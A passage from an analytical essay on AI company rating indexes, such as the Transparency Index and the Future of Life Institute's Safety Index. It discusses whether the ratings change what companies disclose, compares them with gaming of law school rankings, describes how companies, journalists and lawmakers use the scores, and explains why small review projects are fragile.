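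The Safety Index provides weaker evidence. Meta promises in its latest safety framework to publish a specification of how its models should behave, which is one of the index's indicators. Meta may want a better grade, or it may be following OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish such documents. xAI has published its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot Grok, after two unauthorised changes in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. The index records the publication as a sign of openness, but a public scandal is the more likely cause.

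On the subject the Institute cares about most, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause dangerous development while the Institute was grading them. They might have weakened those promises further without the index, but that is hard to test.

The effects of the ratings are hard to test because the reviewers try to include every leading developer, leaving no similar unrated companies to compare with the rated ones. New laws make the problem worse. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about training data in 2026 because the EU now requires a public summary, and they aligned their indicators with the EU's template. If those scores rise, the law will be a more obvious explanation than the ratings.

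A reviewer could get some evidence of whether an index changes what companies disclose by secretly tracking a second list of facts, similar to the scored ones. If companies began to disclose the scored facts but not those on the secret list, the index would probably be the cause. If they disclosed more of both, the cause would probably be something else. The reviewer could publish the second list a few years later so that others could check the result.

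### Lessons from law school rankings

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools reacted to the annual rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. They interviewed deans, other administrators and professors, and found that the rankings had changed the schools they were supposed to measure. They describe two ways this happens.

The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a school's score came from a survey of its reputation, and people who knew little about a school could rely on its previous rank. Applicants also used the rankings, so a school that dropped a few places could lose strong students and then drop further. The second is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a single number. The rankings placed a small school that trained local lawyers above or below a large one that produced legal scholars,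 as if they differed only in quality, and tiny differences in score began to look important.

Schools responded by moving money towards whatever the magazine counted. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high test scores, which left less for students who needed financial help. Some also manipulated the figures. A school could place students with low scores in a part-time programme, whose students the magazine didn't count, or give its unemployed graduates temporary jobs so they counted as employed.

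AI companies show some of this behaviour, but there is less evidence of it. Wan and colleagues say that companies' answers now address the exact elements needed for a point. Targeting a law school ranking can waste money that would otherwise help students, but targeting a transparency index is mostly welcome because an answer written to earn a point also informs the public.

A yes-or-no indicator does harm when a company can earn the point with less information. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 processors and 2,048 Google TPUs. In 2025 it gave only a rough total for its new model and an approximate split between the two makers. Both answers earned the point, so the indicator gives companies no reason to be more exact than the rule requires. Reviewers could reduce this problem by giving half a point for an approximate answer.

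Ranks in the Transparency Index have not become self-fulfilling. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Grades in the Safety Index are at more risk of becoming self-fulfilling, because most panel members stay from one edition to the next and may remember the previous grades. The Institute could show a few new members the evidence without the companies' names, although they would probably recognise some of the companies.

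### Companies in the middle

Five companies in the 2025 Transparency Index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, ratings may push the worst performers to improve without encouraging any company to aim for the top rank.

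Scores from earlier years give this only weak support. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five fell from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, mostly because Amazon rose from 12 to 41 points in 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports. The other four have hardly moved closer together, with a gap of 18 points in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

The companies also couldn't have aimed precisely for the middle, because most of the indicators they faced in 2025 were new. Four of the five wrote their own reports before anyone had a score, and the Index team wrote Anthropic's. The companies may simply make similar decisions because they have similar businesses and similar lawyers. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of the others on fewer than 70. Wan and colleagues found no evidence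 that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

### How others use and dispute the scores

Companies cite the ratings when the results favor them. In 2024, IBM used its Transparency Index score on its research blog to present Granite as one of the world's most transparent language models. That was fair, since IBM had scored 64 and the average was 58. Customers should still check which model the score was for, because a company can advertise an old score after releasing a less open model.

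Other companies object to what the ratings leave out. In July 2025, after the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI had published new grades, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the Guardian that the reports did not take all of the company's safety work into account. This is almost certainly true of every company in every review, because reviewers can't see unpublished work. But Google DeepMind could resolve much of this problem by publishing more. The objection would be stronger if the company named public work that the reviewers had missed.

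Journalists tend to report the results as a contest. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) fairly reported both Anthropic's first place and the finding that the whole industry was doing badly, but readers may not guess from "think tank" that the Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, went further and called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The panel had compared only nine companies and given Anthropic a C+, the best of a mediocre set of grades. Krishan used the phrase to set up a criticism of Anthropic's military work, but it still presents that grade as proof of safety.

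The same article shows how the evidence behind a rating can be more useful to a journalist than the rank. Krishan highlights the panel's criticism of Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", which readers would miss if they saw only the overall grade.

Wan and colleagues hope that investors will use their Index too, but they give no example of one who has. An investor would probably learn more from the evidence behind a rating than from the total score. The Safety Index's lists of lawsuits and data leaks are directly relevant to what a company might have to pay, whereas the grade it gives a company also reflects subjects such as plans for superintelligence.

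Lawmakers may be the most important users. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the team's own account of its influence, and many other groups were asking for similar rules. But its members also work on policy directly. Bommasani helped write the EU's Code and was the first-named author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded California's disclosure law.

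If the indexes influence legislation, judging them only by whether companies try to improve their scores would understate their effect. That influence would also give reviewers an interest in the outcome. A team that has argued for disclosure laws may be inclined to interpret falling scores as a reason for more such laws, so readers should check that interpretation against the companies' disclosures.

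### Why review projects are fragile

A rating is most useful when someone repeats it, but that takes a lot of work. The 2025 Transparency Index had eight authors, involved long discussions with companies, and took a year from designing the indicators to publishing the paper. An organisation with paid staff produces the Safety Index about twice a year.

AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone and without funding, stopped in September 2025, less than a year and a half after its launch. Stein-Perlman's second site, AISafetyClaims.org, which examined companies' claims about the safety of their models, was also last updated that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. One person can start a review quickly and without needing permission, but nobody automatically takes over when that person moves on.

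The end of AI Lab Watch also made work for the Institute, which uses the site's list of companies' safety research in its existential safety domain. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute had to add research published since the list was last updated, as well as work by companies the site had never covered. The Institute also depends on SaferAI for indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, on the AI Whistleblower Initiative for help with whistleblowing policies, and on several outside groups for benchmark results. If one of these groups stopped work, the Institute would have to replace its contribution or drop the indicators that rely on it.

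Funding can help a rating project survive but make it less independent. AI Lab Watch had no funder to please, but it also lacked the money to hire a successor. A larger project can last longer, but its donors may have strong views on AI, and companies may expect favourable treatment. Reviewers can reduce the risk of bias by taking money from several sources, refusing it from companies they rate, and publishing the name of every large donor.

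Whoever runs a small project can also plan for its end by publishing the data, the scoring rules and the date of the last check under a licence that allows reuse, so that another team can continue the work.
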